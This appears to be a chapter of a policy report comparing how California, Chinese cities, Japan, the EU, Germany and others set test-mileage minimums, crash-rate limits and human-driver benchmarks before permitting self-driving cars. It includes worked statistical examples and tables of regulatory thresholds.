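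A million miles of driving would support the company's safety claim only if the car had no police-reported crashes. Even a car ten times safer than human drivers would have a 28% chance of at least one such crash over that distance. If the rule allowed one crash, the company would need about 1.4 million miles for the same confidence.

A higher minimum would also be harder for small companies to meet than for large ones. The 100 cars in SFCTA's example would need 400 days for each stage, or 50 days if they drove 200 miles a day. A start-up with ten cars driving 25 miles a day would need 11 years and might never finish, while a thousand taxis working 20 hours a day at 20 miles per hour would finish in under three days. A distance alone is therefore a poor way to hold every company to the same standard, though that doesn't justify letting untested cars onto the streets.

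SFCTA supported its request with the case of Cruise, whose car struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 after the company had tested for millions of miles. The case suggests that the DMV's 50,000 miles is too few, but SFCTA's million probably wouldn't have exposed the fault either, since Cruise's millions didn't. No mileage that a company could complete before launch would reliably include situations this rare.

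### Limits on crash rates

Besides a longer distance, SFCTA wanted the DMV to set limits on the rates of collisions, injuries, deaths, vehicle immobilizations and disengagements, and to be required to act when a company exceeded one. It also wanted early permits to restrict the size and type of area, the roads, hours and weather, and the number of cars, with each expansion depending on results. It argued that under the draft, a company could name all of California as its operational design domain (ODD), drive the length of the state and back 30 times, and qualify for deployment.

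The DMV required testing "throughout" the operational design domain, and it could reject an application that relied on 60 long freeway trips. But neither the draft nor the final text specifies how a company must spread its miles. The rule for trucks adds that testing must cover all the conditions in which the system will operate, but the rule for cars omits this wording, even though cars will face far more varied streets.

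The San Francisco County Transportation Authority suggested defining unreasonable risk by comparing the cars with an unimpaired, attentive human licensed to drive the same type of vehicle, under comparable conditions in the same operational design domain (the roads and conditions the cars are designed to handle). Nobody has measured the crash rate of such drivers, so the DMV would have had to estimate it before it could enforce the limit.

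Crash-rate limits also wouldn't work at the early stages. Over 50,000 miles, a car with no crashes has a rate of zero and a car with one has six times the human rate, but the difference may be luck. SFCTA wrote that with such low minimums, only after deployment would crashes become frequent enough to assess safety. Its limits would therefore have worked mainly as conditions for keeping or expanding a permit, which is close to the stepwise growth that Bishop and colleagues worked out mathematically.

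Calculating even a simple crash rate requires crashes and miles from the same period, but SFCTA found that the draft didn't ask for both. An applicant had to report its crashes for the past year but its miles for the whole testing period. Suppose a company had driven 300,000 miles over three years, including 100,000 in the past year, and had three crashes in that year. The reported figures would give a rate of one crash per 100,000 miles, but the true rate for the year was about one per 33,000.

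The final application rules still ask for the two periods, but companies must now also report their test miles every month, so the DMV can match them itself. The DMV also replaced the simple count of crashes with copies of the reports companies send to federal regulators. SFCTA had complained that a count didn't show how badly anyone was hurt.

The DMV revised its draft twice, in December 2025 and January 2026, and left all the mileage minimums unchanged. It set no limit on any crash rate.

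### What the companies objected to

Companies had more success, mainly in reducing what they must report along with their miles. The California DMV records their objections and its replies.

The draft required a company to send the DMV a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Companies objected that "material" was undefined and that documenting every change would be a burden, and the DMV dropped the requirement. The DMV will now get a new description of the safety case only when a company files an application or the DMV requests one. SFCTA had instead asked that the DMV decide which changes mattered and that every company resubmit its safety case at least once a year, because many small changes can add up to a different system. Companies also don't have to drive new test miles when they change their software, so by dropping the requirement the DMV gave up one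 of its few routine chances to review those changes.

Companies also objected to having to explain the cause of every hard-braking event, which would have meant reviewing each one by hand. Truck companies objected to having to list every route they would use. The DMV accepted both objections.

The changes to the mileage rules were small. The DMV clarified which reports a truck company must supply before its miles in other states count. It also corrected a mistake in the draft, which would have required truck companies to drive 250,000 miles without a safety driver in order to expand their driverless testing area. The final rule requires a safety driver for those miles, because a company may not drive in the new area without one until the DMV approves the expansion.

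The best argument against tying mileage to changes is that waiting for a new permit could delay improvements. The DMV removed an eighth item from its draft list, changes to how police and firefighters interact with the car, for this reason. Other improvements face the same delay. A company that wants to replace an old vehicle with a model that has better sensors must first drive 25,000 miles, and Inside Global Tech advises companies to plan for that time. For a large fleet, the delay may be a few days of driving plus the DMV's review, which is worth it to check that a new vehicle works. For a small company, it could be months.

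### The rise and fall of the disengagement

A count of miles doesn't measure how well the car drove. For years, California used disengagement reports to judge that. In these reports, companies testing on its roads listed each time the ADS switched off or a test driver took over. Anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements to get a failure ratio, by which a company with one disengagement in 10,000 miles appeared ten times better than a company with one in 1,000.

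The ratio depends heavily on what a company tells its test drivers to do. Suppose two companies use identical cars, and each company's cars meet 20 awkward situations in 10,000 miles. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, so they take over 20 times, or once every 500 miles. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, so they take over twice, or once every 5,000 miles. The second company appears ten times better, although its cars are no safer and its testing is more dangerous. A company can also improve its ratio by moving its tests from downtown San Francisco to quiet suburbs. If a regulator had made the ratio a pass mark, it would have rewarded companies for telling drivers to take over later and for testing on easier roads.

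The DMV's first draft would have expanded disengagement reporting, and the whole industry opposed this. Companies argued that drivers often switch the system off for routine reasons or as a precaution, and that other measures are more closely related to safety. The DMV agreed and abolished the reports. SFCTA had wanted to keep them and cap the disengagement rate.

The DMV was right that the ratio couldn't rank companies, and researchers had already warned against using its trend to predict future safety. But the reports could still show a change worth asking about, such as one company's drivers taking over twice as often after a software update while following the same instructions on the same streets. The DMV will no longer routinely receive that information.

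Instead of disengagements, companies testing with a safety driver must report system failures every month. A system failure, formally a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", is a malfunction in the ADS or the vehicle that prevents the ADS from driving reliably. Each time a test driver takes over because of one, the company must report the time, the location and the cause in plain language. It can't leave out a failure because a later simulation predicted that no crash would have followed. The requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, so there is no long record of data yet.

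This measure should remove most of the routine takeovers, but a company still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. Suppose every sensor and computer is working, but the ADS wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop, and the test driver brakes. The DMV could insist that this was a failure, because the definition includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and the report's list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users. The company could equally argue that the system worked as designed. If companies read the definition differently, their failure rates will be no easier to compare than their disengagement rates were, and the takeovers they leave out may be the ones that reveal most about how well the ADS makes driving decisions.

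Once there is no safety driver to take over, companies report vehicle immobilizations instead of takeovers. This measure suits city streets, but it misses cars that keep moving when they should have stopped.

Companies must also report hard braking during both kinds of testing, which can reveal a car that brakes for no reason and risks being hit from behind. The final rule covers braking that slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour), with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. After companies complained that the draft would catch harmless or even sensible braking, the DMV limited the reports to roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, where it considers unexpected braking more dangerous. The usual limit in California's residential and business districts is 25, so companies would seldom have to report needless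 hard braking on San Francisco's streets.

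## How do China, Japan and other countries grant permits in stages?

China requires much shorter test distances than California, but a car must cover them without breaking traffic law or causing a crash. Japan's traffic law sets no distance. The Japanese standard is that a car should avoid every accident that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

### China's stages

China's 2021 national rules, issued by the ministries of industry, public security and transport, cover road tests and "demonstration applications" on public roads. The industry ministry's draft defines a road test as a trial of the automated driving functions, and a demonstration application as a trial service that carries people or goods. Provinces and cities write the detailed rules and handle applications, and many have added later stages in which companies may charge for the service.

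The stages differ from city to city. In Beijing, a company must complete road tests, demonstrations and a safety assessment before it can apply to run a pilot service, according to Huanqiu's report on the city's regulations. In Shanghai, the stages are road tests, demonstration applications, demonstration operations and then commercial operations.

Testing starts on a closed track. Chongqing's Commission of Economy and Information Technology requires a report on the track tests from a national-level vehicle inspection body before the car goes on public roads. A draft Beijing standard, *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, lists what a track test covers, including traffic signals, pedestrians, surrounding vehicles, emergency maneuvers and driverless operation. It puts the methods for testing at night and in bad weather in an informative appendix,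 which normally makes them optional.

Before a demonstration, the car must also drive on the roads it will serve. Xinhua Silk Road reported that the draft national rules set the minimum at 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers (621 miles). Chongqing sets the same minimum and requires that the car have no traffic violations or at-fault crashes.

The national rules are still in use. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, lists no replacement for them, and the region of Xinjiang based new measures on them in September 2026, with the same minimum for cars with a safety officer on board. Most of the local figures below come from the guide. Its compiler used language models to prepare it and warns that it is not authoritative, so a company planning an application would need to check the official texts.

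### What 1,000 kilometers can show

Either 1,000 kilometers or 240 hours satisfies the rule, so the 240-hour option hardly matters. A car averaging 30 kilometers per hour covers 1,000 kilometers in about 33 hours, and it would reach 240 hours first only if it averaged less than about 4 kilometers per hour.

If a car drives 621 miles (1,000 kilometers) without a crash, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence only that it crashes less than once in about 207 miles. A car could therefore pass with a crash rate 1,450 times that of American drivers. The distance was short even by the standards of the time. According to the industry ministry's drafting note for the 2021 rules, more than 400 test plates had been issued and over 2 million kilometers driven, or roughly 5,000 kilometers per plate.

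Traffic violations are more common than crashes, so banning them makes the test somewhat harder to pass. But the test applies to each car separately, even though all the cars in a fleet may run the same software. Suppose 20 identical cars each break a traffic rule once every 5,000 kilometers on average. After 1,000 kilometers each, about 16 of them will have clean records and qualify, but the fleet will have committed about four violations in 20,000 kilometers. By adding up the records, an authority could learn far more about the software than any single car's record shows, without further testing.

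Counting only crashes for which the self-driving car was responsible can also miss crashes it helped cause. If the car brakes for no reason and the driver behind runs into it, the police may well blame that driver, and the crash is then not counted against the car.

### Removing the safety officer

Most Chinese authorities require more driving before a car may run with nobody in the driver's seat. Xinjiang raises the minimum from 1,000 to 5,000 kilometers when the safety officer is remote. It also keeps test routes away from expressways, long tunnels and heavily populated areas, so its permits involve little driving in dense city traffic.

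Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, has one of the most detailed sets of thresholds, in force since May 2026:

| Before a company may start | It generally needs |
|---|---|
| Paid service | 30,000 km of demonstration or paid-pilot driving in China, or 10,000 km of demonstration in Pingshan; also 240 hours or 1,000 km of demonstration by each car on the planned routes |
| Driverless road tests | 15,000 km of road tests in Pingshan by cars of the same configuration (up to five may pool their distance) |
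| Driverless demonstration | 8,000 km of driverless road tests |
| Paid driverless service | 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration by each car |

Under the rule in the first row, a kilometer driven in Pingshan in effect counts as much as three driven elsewhere in China. This is more flexible than California's rule for light vehicles, which counts no miles from other states, but a fixed ratio doesn't account for how similar the streets elsewhere are to Pingshan's.

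Jiangmen, another city in the same province, judges companies mainly on experience. To run a paid service without anyone in the driver's seat, a company must have at least 20 licensed or registered test vehicles in China, 200,000 kilometers of road tests and 100,000 kilometers of demonstrations. For a passenger service, it must also have carried 10,000 passengers.

The three driverless steps in Pingshan total 24,000 kilometers, or about 15,000 miles, for the first car. A company could complete them without a crash and still have cars that crash up to 60 times as often as American drivers. That maximum falls to nine times for California's 100,000 miles and about five times for Jiangmen's 300,000 kilometers.

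Remote supervision also limits how fast a fleet can grow. Jiangmen requires at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. Shanghai's measures of October 2026 start with one officer per car and allow one for every three cars only with official approval. A fleet of 300 driverless cars would need 100 to 300 officers on each shift. Both ratios remove much of the saving from taking the driver out of the car, though neither legally caps the size of the fleet.

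Shanghai also requires official approval before a company makes a material change to its software, but minor updates during the testing stages need only paperwork. The approval requirement fills a gap in California's mileage rules. However, officials must be able to tell a material change from a minor one, which is hard when a company retrains a neural network.

Tianjin has proposed a fuller assessment before commercial pilots. Its draft, open for comment until October 8, 2026, covers track tests, simulation, test mileage, crash rates and the "critical intervention rate", which measures how often a person has to step in. That rate would have the same weakness as California's abandoned disengagement reports unless the city defines "critical intervention" precisely and audits the logs.

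### A national standard with a human comparator

Local authorities decide in stages where a car may drive and whether its operator may charge customers. A manufacturer needs separate national approval to sell the vehicle type. Under Shanghai's measures, a company can run a commercial service only with vehicles in the industry ministry's product catalogue, so a taxi that has passed every local stage still needs national approval.

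Since November 2023, the ministry has been piloting that approval for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in a law-firm commentary that a vehicle must first win product approval and may then drive in a limited area with a safety officer in the driver's seat. Under these conditions, the pilot can't produce a driverless taxi service. The ministry approved the first two models, both Level 3, in December 2025. In *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets*, Ma (2026) describes the special license plates that followed.

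China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2027, and applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking. The 2024 standard it replaces was voluntary, according to *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026).

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarizes the industry ministry's account of how approval will work. Inspectors will review the maker's safety processes and safety file, then run confirmation tests on a track, on public roads and in simulation. The system must perform at least as well as a "qualified and attentive driver". The account includes no crash rate, failure rate or test mileage. The ministry says the standard covers the core technical requirements of the UN rules adopted in June 2026, which China helped write.

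Nobody has measured the crash rate of attentive drivers, so inspectors will have to compare automated vehicles with such drivers one situation at a time. China's industry plan for 2026–2030 has the higher policy goal of making automated vehicles substantially safer than human drivers, but a vehicle that only matched an attentive driver could still win approval.

Under a draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, a qualified testing body would also have to confirm that an automated vehicle obeys traffic rules before its maker could get approval for it. The public security ministry is preparing a mandatory standard for this test. The test would give inspectors clear criteria, such as whether a car stops at a red light, but a car that obeys every rule can still hit a pedestrian who crosses illegally.

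### Who decides in a Chinese city

Meeting the minimum distance does not entitle a company to a permit. A joint group from the industry, police and transport departments usually decides on local approval. Under an earlier set of rules from Beijing's transport commission, such a group took the opinions of an expert committee and confirmed applications in its meeting minutes. Those rules described the procedure but gave no criterion for how much risk is acceptable.

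Some of the deciding bodies also have an interest in the outcome. Beijing's regulations make the same city department responsible for promoting the autonomous vehicle industry and for managing road tests and demonstrations (Standing Committee of the Beijing Municipal People's Congress, 2024). In Pingshan, the development and reform bureau leads the group that reviews applications. A city competing for investment has a reason to interpret a vague criterion generously, so published thresholds are more valuable in such places. However, the police can object, and a department that works closely with the industry will understand the technology better than most.

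*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* gives no mileage threshold for Wuhan or Guangzhou, although both cities have had local laws on self-driving vehicles since early 2025. Wuhan already had more than 300 driverless cars in mid-2024, so a large fleet doesn't mean that a city publishes much about its criteria.

### Japan's foreseeable and preventable accidents

Japan's transport ministry said in its 2018 safety guidelines that an automated vehicle should cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable accident involving injury or death within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. The same two conditions, that an accident be reasonably foreseeable and preventable, later appeared in the UN regulation for Level 3 systems.

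An accident counts against the car only if it was both foreseeable and preventable. Suppose a taxi is passing parked vans at 20 miles per hour and a pedestrian steps out between them, which anyone can foresee. If the car takes three-quarters of a second to react and then brakes hard, it needs about 12 meters to stop. It must avoid a pedestrian who appears 15 meters ahead, but hitting one who appears 8 meters ahead would not count against it, because it could not stop in time.

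That second collision is unpreventable only if 20 miles per hour was a reasonable speed. At 10 miles per hour, the car would have stopped in less than 5 meters. To decide what speed is reasonable for passing the vans, Japanese carmakers use a model of a competent and careful driver.

The Japanese standard can be stricter than a limit on deaths per mile. An ADS that halved road deaths would still breach it by causing one death that a careful driver would have prevented. Engineers can also apply the standard to each simulated crash by asking whether a careful driver would have prevented it, but this doesn't give them a crash rate for real streets.

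A driverless service in Japan needs two approvals. The transport ministry approves the vehicle's automated driving system and the conditions in which it may operate. Under a revision of the Road Traffic Act that took effect in April 2023, the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, then decides whether to permit the service. The operator submits a plan covering the vehicles, route and hours, and must arrange for someone to supervise from the vehicle or remotely. For a passenger or delivery service, the commission also consults the local mayor and considers whether the service would benefit residents, which isn't part of American or Chinese safety thresholds.

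The first Level 4 service under this law opened in May 2023 in the town of Eiheiji, with small carts running at up to 12 kilometers per hour along a former railway line. A vehicle at that speed, with the same reaction time and braking as the taxi, stops in just over 3 meters, so almost every foreseeable collision is preventable. That makes a slow service on a quiet route the easiest kind to justify under the Japanese standard, but such a service provides little evidence about the safety of a taxi in central Tokyo.

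### Singapore, South Korea and Dubai

Singapore tests self-driving cars in stages. Before a car may drive on public roads with a safety operator, it must pass an assessment known as Milestone 1, which includes driving on a purpose-built test circuit. The Land Transport Authority then decides how much freedom the car gets. The 2017 rules that govern these trials let the authority attach conditions to each one, but they set no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate.

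South Korea's land ministry issues temporary permits for individual vehicles. When it allowed a driverless passenger car onto public roads in Seoul in June 2024, it had the company start with a test driver in the passenger seat before running the car empty. In 2025, South Korea added a certification route for automated vehicles that national safety standards don't yet cover, so that makers could sell them to businesses. Under Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023, the Roads and Transport Authority both sets the technical requirements and licenses the vehicles.

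| Place | Driving required before a paid driverless service | Main check on the car | Limit on the fleet | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pingshan | 15,000 km of road tests, 8,000 km driverless, then 1,000 km or 240 hours per car | Road tests and demonstrations | Each car must qualify | District working group |
| Jiangmen | 300,000 km by the company, plus 1,000 km or 240 hours per car | Road tests and demonstrations | At least one remote officer per three cars | City industry, police and transport bureaus |
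| Japan | None in the Road Traffic Act | Ministry approval of the ADS | Vehicles listed in the operator's plan | Transport ministry and prefectural commission |
| Singapore | None in the 2017 rules | Graded driving assessments | Decided case by case | Land Transport Authority |

When the law sets no minimum test distance, officials can require more of a taxi that will drive in a crowded city center than of a shuttle on a quiet campus. But outsiders can't check whether two applicants faced the same test. Singapore could keep its flexibility and still let outsiders check by publishing each car's assessment results and the reasons for approval.

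## What failure rate does European Union law name, and does it bind?

European Union law gives one failure rate for driverless vehicles, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (one death in 10 million hours). The figure appears in a footnote as an example, and a manufacturer may choose another. The law's firmer requirements cover particular situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives both the failure rate and its legal status. The regulation sets the type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, such as city taxis and shuttles, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves.

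### What the footnote is attached to

Under point 7.1.1 of the regulation's Annex II, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and derives its validation targets from them. It must take into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art in technology, but only "where available". The footnote to "accident data" describes 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when vehicles first enter the market. The manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can show an absence of unreasonable risk.

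The binding requirement is a comparison with human driving. Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. Nolte and colleagues treat this as the same definition as in UN Regulation No. 157, but the UN comparison is with a competently and carefully driven vehicle. The EU definition doesn't specify competent and careful driving, so an automated driving system (ADS) that only matched average traffic, including drunk drivers, could arguably meet it.

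The maker must do this comparison for the vehicle's overall risk and again for each safety-relevant scenario. The second comparison can reveal dangers that the total hides. *Risk Management Core* (2023) estimates that people in Berlin drive 359 million hours a year and that about one person dies at a crosswalk every six years, or one per 2.2 billion hours of driving. An ADS that killed one person at a crosswalk every 10 million hours and nobody anywhere else would match the footnote's figure, but at crosswalks it would be more than 200 times as deadly as Berlin's drivers. The Berlin estimate rests on very few deaths, but even a large error would not close that gap.

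### Where the number came from

The regulation attributes the figure to "current accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU" but includes no calculation. Two years later, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published guidance titled *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*. In it, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) call the footnote "merely one example" of how a maker might use accident data. They write that the figure was extrapolated from available data but don't show how.

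Anyone can still check whether the failure rate is plausible. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports German death rates for 2019, and France's transport infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2022), calculated a death rate for city buses and coaches. The table converts these rates to deaths per hour by assuming average speeds.

| Human driving | Deaths per billion km | Assumed speed | Deaths per hour |
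|---|---|---|---|
| German motorways, 2019 | 1.1 | 100 km/h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All German roads, 2019 | 4.0 | 40 km/h | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| American urban roads, 2024 | 6.3 | 32 km/h | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| French city buses and coaches, 2012–2019 | 29.2 | 18 km/h | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The footnote's figure therefore roughly matches the rate for European driving, probably rounded to a power of ten. It is close to the rate on German motorways and somewhat lower than the rate on German roads overall, but falls far short of the thousandfold improvement that Mobileye's engineers proposed.

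### One figure for buses, trucks and cars

The table also shows why a single figure works poorly for cities. French city buses have about five times that rate, probably because a bus is heavy and spends all day among pedestrians. A driverless bus could be several times safer than the buses it replaced and still be above 10⁻⁷. Deaths per vehicle-hour also doesn't account for the number of passengers, though a bus may carry 40 people where a taxi carries one.

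The figure can be too lenient for slow vehicles. At 25 km/h, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals the German average of 4.0 deaths per billion kilometers. At 15 km/h, a plausible speed for a taxi in a crowded city center, it equals 6.7 deaths per billion kilometers, two-thirds more than the average.

Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that a figure for the whole transport system doesn't reflect particular vehicles, uses or places. They suggest deriving a separate threshold for each use, comparing shuttles with buses, driverless taxis with human-driven taxis, and driverless trucks with human-driven trucks. They also warn that accident data mix careful drivers with everyone else, and suggest that a manufacturer could set a stricter threshold to compensate. All of this guidance is voluntary.

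The pairing gives makers some room to choose an easy comparison. A company with a small, light shuttle could use the French bus record to propose a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times as high as the footnote's. It would have to justify the choice, and the authority could object that a 3-tonne vehicle should not have the death rate of a 15-tonne one, but the regulation sets no number for resolving the dispute. If data on a comparable service don't exist, the guidance allows the maker to rely on expert judgment.

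The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected to this freedom before the rules were final. In its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* (2022), ETSC asked for authorities rather than makers to set the criteria, and for the criteria to be stricter than current accident rates. The EU aims to halve road deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030, and vehicles that only match today's traffic would not help. ETSC also asked that serious injuries count as well as deaths.

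The Commission could have published separate failure rates for taxis, buses and trucks, which would have left makers less room to pick their own benchmark. The best argument for leaving the choice to makers is that services differ too much for a single rate. The bus figures support that argument, but separate rates would account for the differences.

### Thirty million hours

The zero-failure formula requires 30 million hours (3 ÷ 10⁻⁷) of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the footnote's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. At 30 km/h, that is 900 million kilometers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving 20 hours a day would need 41 years to drive that far, and a single death during the test would raise the requirement to 47 million hours.

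The guidance therefore allows other methods, including scenario-based simulation and running the current software on complete recordings of earlier test drives. A maker can also break the failure into parts that happen often enough to measure on the road.

The last method works best when a car has two independent ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path once an hour, and assume pessimistically that every pedestrian it fails to detect dies. To meet a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it may miss one pedestrian in 10 million. If its cameras miss one in 5,000, its laser sensors miss one in 2,000, and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million encounters. Showing each rate with 97.5% confidence takes about 18,400 encounters without a miss by the cameras and 7,400 without a miss by the lasers. Both sensors can be tested on the same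 drives, so 18,400 hours would be enough, instead of 30 million.

The saving in test hours disappears if both sensors fail for the same reason. If heavy spray hides one pedestrian in a million from both at once, the car misses 11 in 10 million, which is eleven times the limit, and 18,400 hours of testing would almost certainly not reveal the problem. Betschinske and colleagues warn that ignoring such dependencies can make this kind of calculation invalid. An authority that receives such a calculation should first ask for evidence that the sensors fail independently.

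### What the vehicle must do in town

The regulation is much more specific about individual situations. These are its main requirements for urban streets:

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h | No collision at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Cyclist in plain view crosses at up to 15 km/h | No collision at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Pedestrian or cyclist emerges from behind an obstruction | Speed at impact at least 20 km/h lower |
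| Vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | No collision, unless another vehicle has just cut in |
| Another road user cuts in | No collision if the time to collision is above a set minimum |

Five kilometers per hour is walking pace, so these limits don't cover a child running at 10 km/h or a cyclist riding at 25 km/h. The ADS must still avoid "reasonably foreseeable collisions" with them, but the law doesn't define that phrase numerically.

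The rule for hidden pedestrians does not specify how far ahead the person appears. At the braking rate the regulation assumes for cut-ins, a car needs about 14 meters to slow from 50 to 30 km/h. If a child steps out from behind a van 10 meters ahead, a car can slow by 20 km/h before impact only if it was driving at about 38 km/h or less. Read literally, the rule would require cars to slow down beside parked vans. In practice, the result depends on the distance the tester chooses. The regulation suggests using scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, as guidance.

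The cut-in rule has a complete formula. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. The ADS must avoid a collision whenever that time, at the moment the other vehicle enters its lane, is above

minimum time = v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2

Here v is the difference in speed in meters per second. For a vehicle whose passengers are all seated and belted, the regulation sets the other values:

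- β, the hardest braking, is 6 meters per second squared.
- ρ, the delay before braking starts, is 0.1 seconds.
- τ, the time the brakes take to reach full force, is 0.3 seconds.

The first term includes a 2 because a vehicle that brakes steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. The last term is halved because the brakes work at about half strength while they build up. At a difference of 60 km/h, v is 16.67 m/s, so the minimum is 16.67 ÷ 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, which matches the value in the regulation's table.

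Suppose a taxi is driving at 50 km/h on a city street and a van pulls into its lane at 20 km/h. At that 30 km/h difference, the minimum time to collision is 0.94 seconds, so the taxi must avoid a crash if the gap is more than about 8 meters. For a bus with standing passengers, the threshold doubles to about 16 meters, because the regulation assumes the bus can brake at only 2.4 meters per second squared. The rule covers only road users who were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before they cut in.

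The same minimum times apply in all weather. A taxi that can't brake at 6 meters per second squared on ice therefore has to drive more slowly there, or its maker has to exclude icy roads from the taxi's operational design domain (ODD).

A maker may depart even from these listed parameters if it documents its own metrics and assumptions, shows that they keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in service. A new vehicle type has no such data yet, so an authority would have good reason to refuse a departure at first approval. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 rely even less on fixed tests, according to a drafting record on GlobalAutoRegs.

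### Who checks

A national type-approval authority, or a technical service working for it, decides whether a vehicle passes. The maker submits a description of the system and its safety concept, but keeps its confidential safety analysis at its own offices, where the authority can inspect it. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, a later addendum to the guidance, Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) describe the authority's job as judging whether the maker's evidence is correct and complete. The authority samples that evidence instead of reproducing it, and runs some tests to check it.

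In addition to any simulation, the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, on a track and on the road, for every listed situation within the vehicle's ODD. The authority chooses the speeds, positions and targets, which makes it harder for a maker to prepare for one exact case. The listed situations include a cyclist riding straight on as the vehicle turns right across the cyclist's path, and a fallen bicycle in the lane. In another test, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 meters per second squared for a harmless object such as a small branch. The tests must also confirm that the vehicle doesn't block the lane by stopping too often, though the regulation doesn't define "too often".

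These tests can expose a bad system, but they can't confirm a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁷. A car that hit one crossing pedestrian in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of passing 100 such tests in a row. For rare failures, the authority relies on the maker's analysis and audits the maker's safety management system. The maker needs a certificate for that system, which lasts at most three years. Even after approval, the maker remains responsible for the vehicle's safety.

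### The limit of 1,500 vehicles

Approval comes with a limit on how many driverless taxis a maker can sell. Until 2026, every vehicle type approved under the regulation came under a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations per type per year across the EU.

The limit caps the harm from a mistaken approval. If a company registered 1,500 taxis on the first day and drove each for 20 hours a day, they would run for about 11 million hours in a year. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would cause about one death, and if they were ten times as dangerous as their maker believed, about eleven. The company could still gather evidence under the limit. If it added another 1,500 taxis at the start of the second year, its fleet would pass 30 million hours in total before that year ended.

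In May 2025, the European Commission (2025) told a member of the European Parliament that it planned to lift the limit for automated valet parking that year and for the other uses by 2026. The parking change came late, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on March 3. The regulation made unlimited numbers possible for valet parking only and left city taxis, shuttles and trucks under the old limit. It took effect on March 24, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). It changed some definitions and parts of Annex III and added an Annex V for parking. It did not change Annex II, so the footnote with the 10⁻⁷ figure is still in the law.

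The parking rules are stricter than those for streets. A self-parking car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting any road user or obstacle in its path, even people who were hidden. Such a rule is realistic only at low speed, where a car can stop within a meter or two.

### Germany also approves the streets

EU type approval covers the vehicle, and member states keep the right to regulate where and how it operates. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving and the 2022 regulation that implements it also require an authority to approve the operating area, meaning the streets on which the vehicles will run. Germany's own permits for Level 4 vehicles are valid only on German roads.

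Nolte and colleagues found that the German regulation contains several incompatible standards of safety. To get an operating area approved, the applicant must show that the vehicles will not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk "typical of local road traffic". Elsewhere, the regulation requires that operation not endanger life and limb at all, and an authority must revoke a permit if it can't rule out such a danger. The section on testing requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver. No car could meet the second standard, and a car exactly as safe as local drivers would meet only the first.

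The local standard suits cities better than an EU-wide average because it compares a self-driving taxi with the traffic it will join. But it is hard to measure, since a district of a few dozen streets may go years without a death. Officials would have to use injuries or citywide figures instead. The local standard also makes approval easier where the streets are already dangerous.

At junctions, the German regulation requires the car to keep a time to collision of more than three seconds. A manufacturer that departs from this must carry out a systematic safety evaluation, for which the regulation cites ISO 26262. Nolte and colleagues note that this is the wrong standard, because ISO 26262 deals with electronic faults, and a car can pull out too close to oncoming traffic without any fault.

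## What is a careful and competent driver, and how is one measured?

UN, Chinese and Japanese rules compare a self-driving car with an attentive human driver, although nobody has measured such a driver's crash rate. UN Regulation No. 157 instead defines the driver by a few numbers, which an engineer can use to calculate whether that driver would have stopped in time in a given crash.

### The driver in Regulation 157

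*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets type-approval rules for automated lane keeping systems. These Level 3 systems drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original text limited them to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

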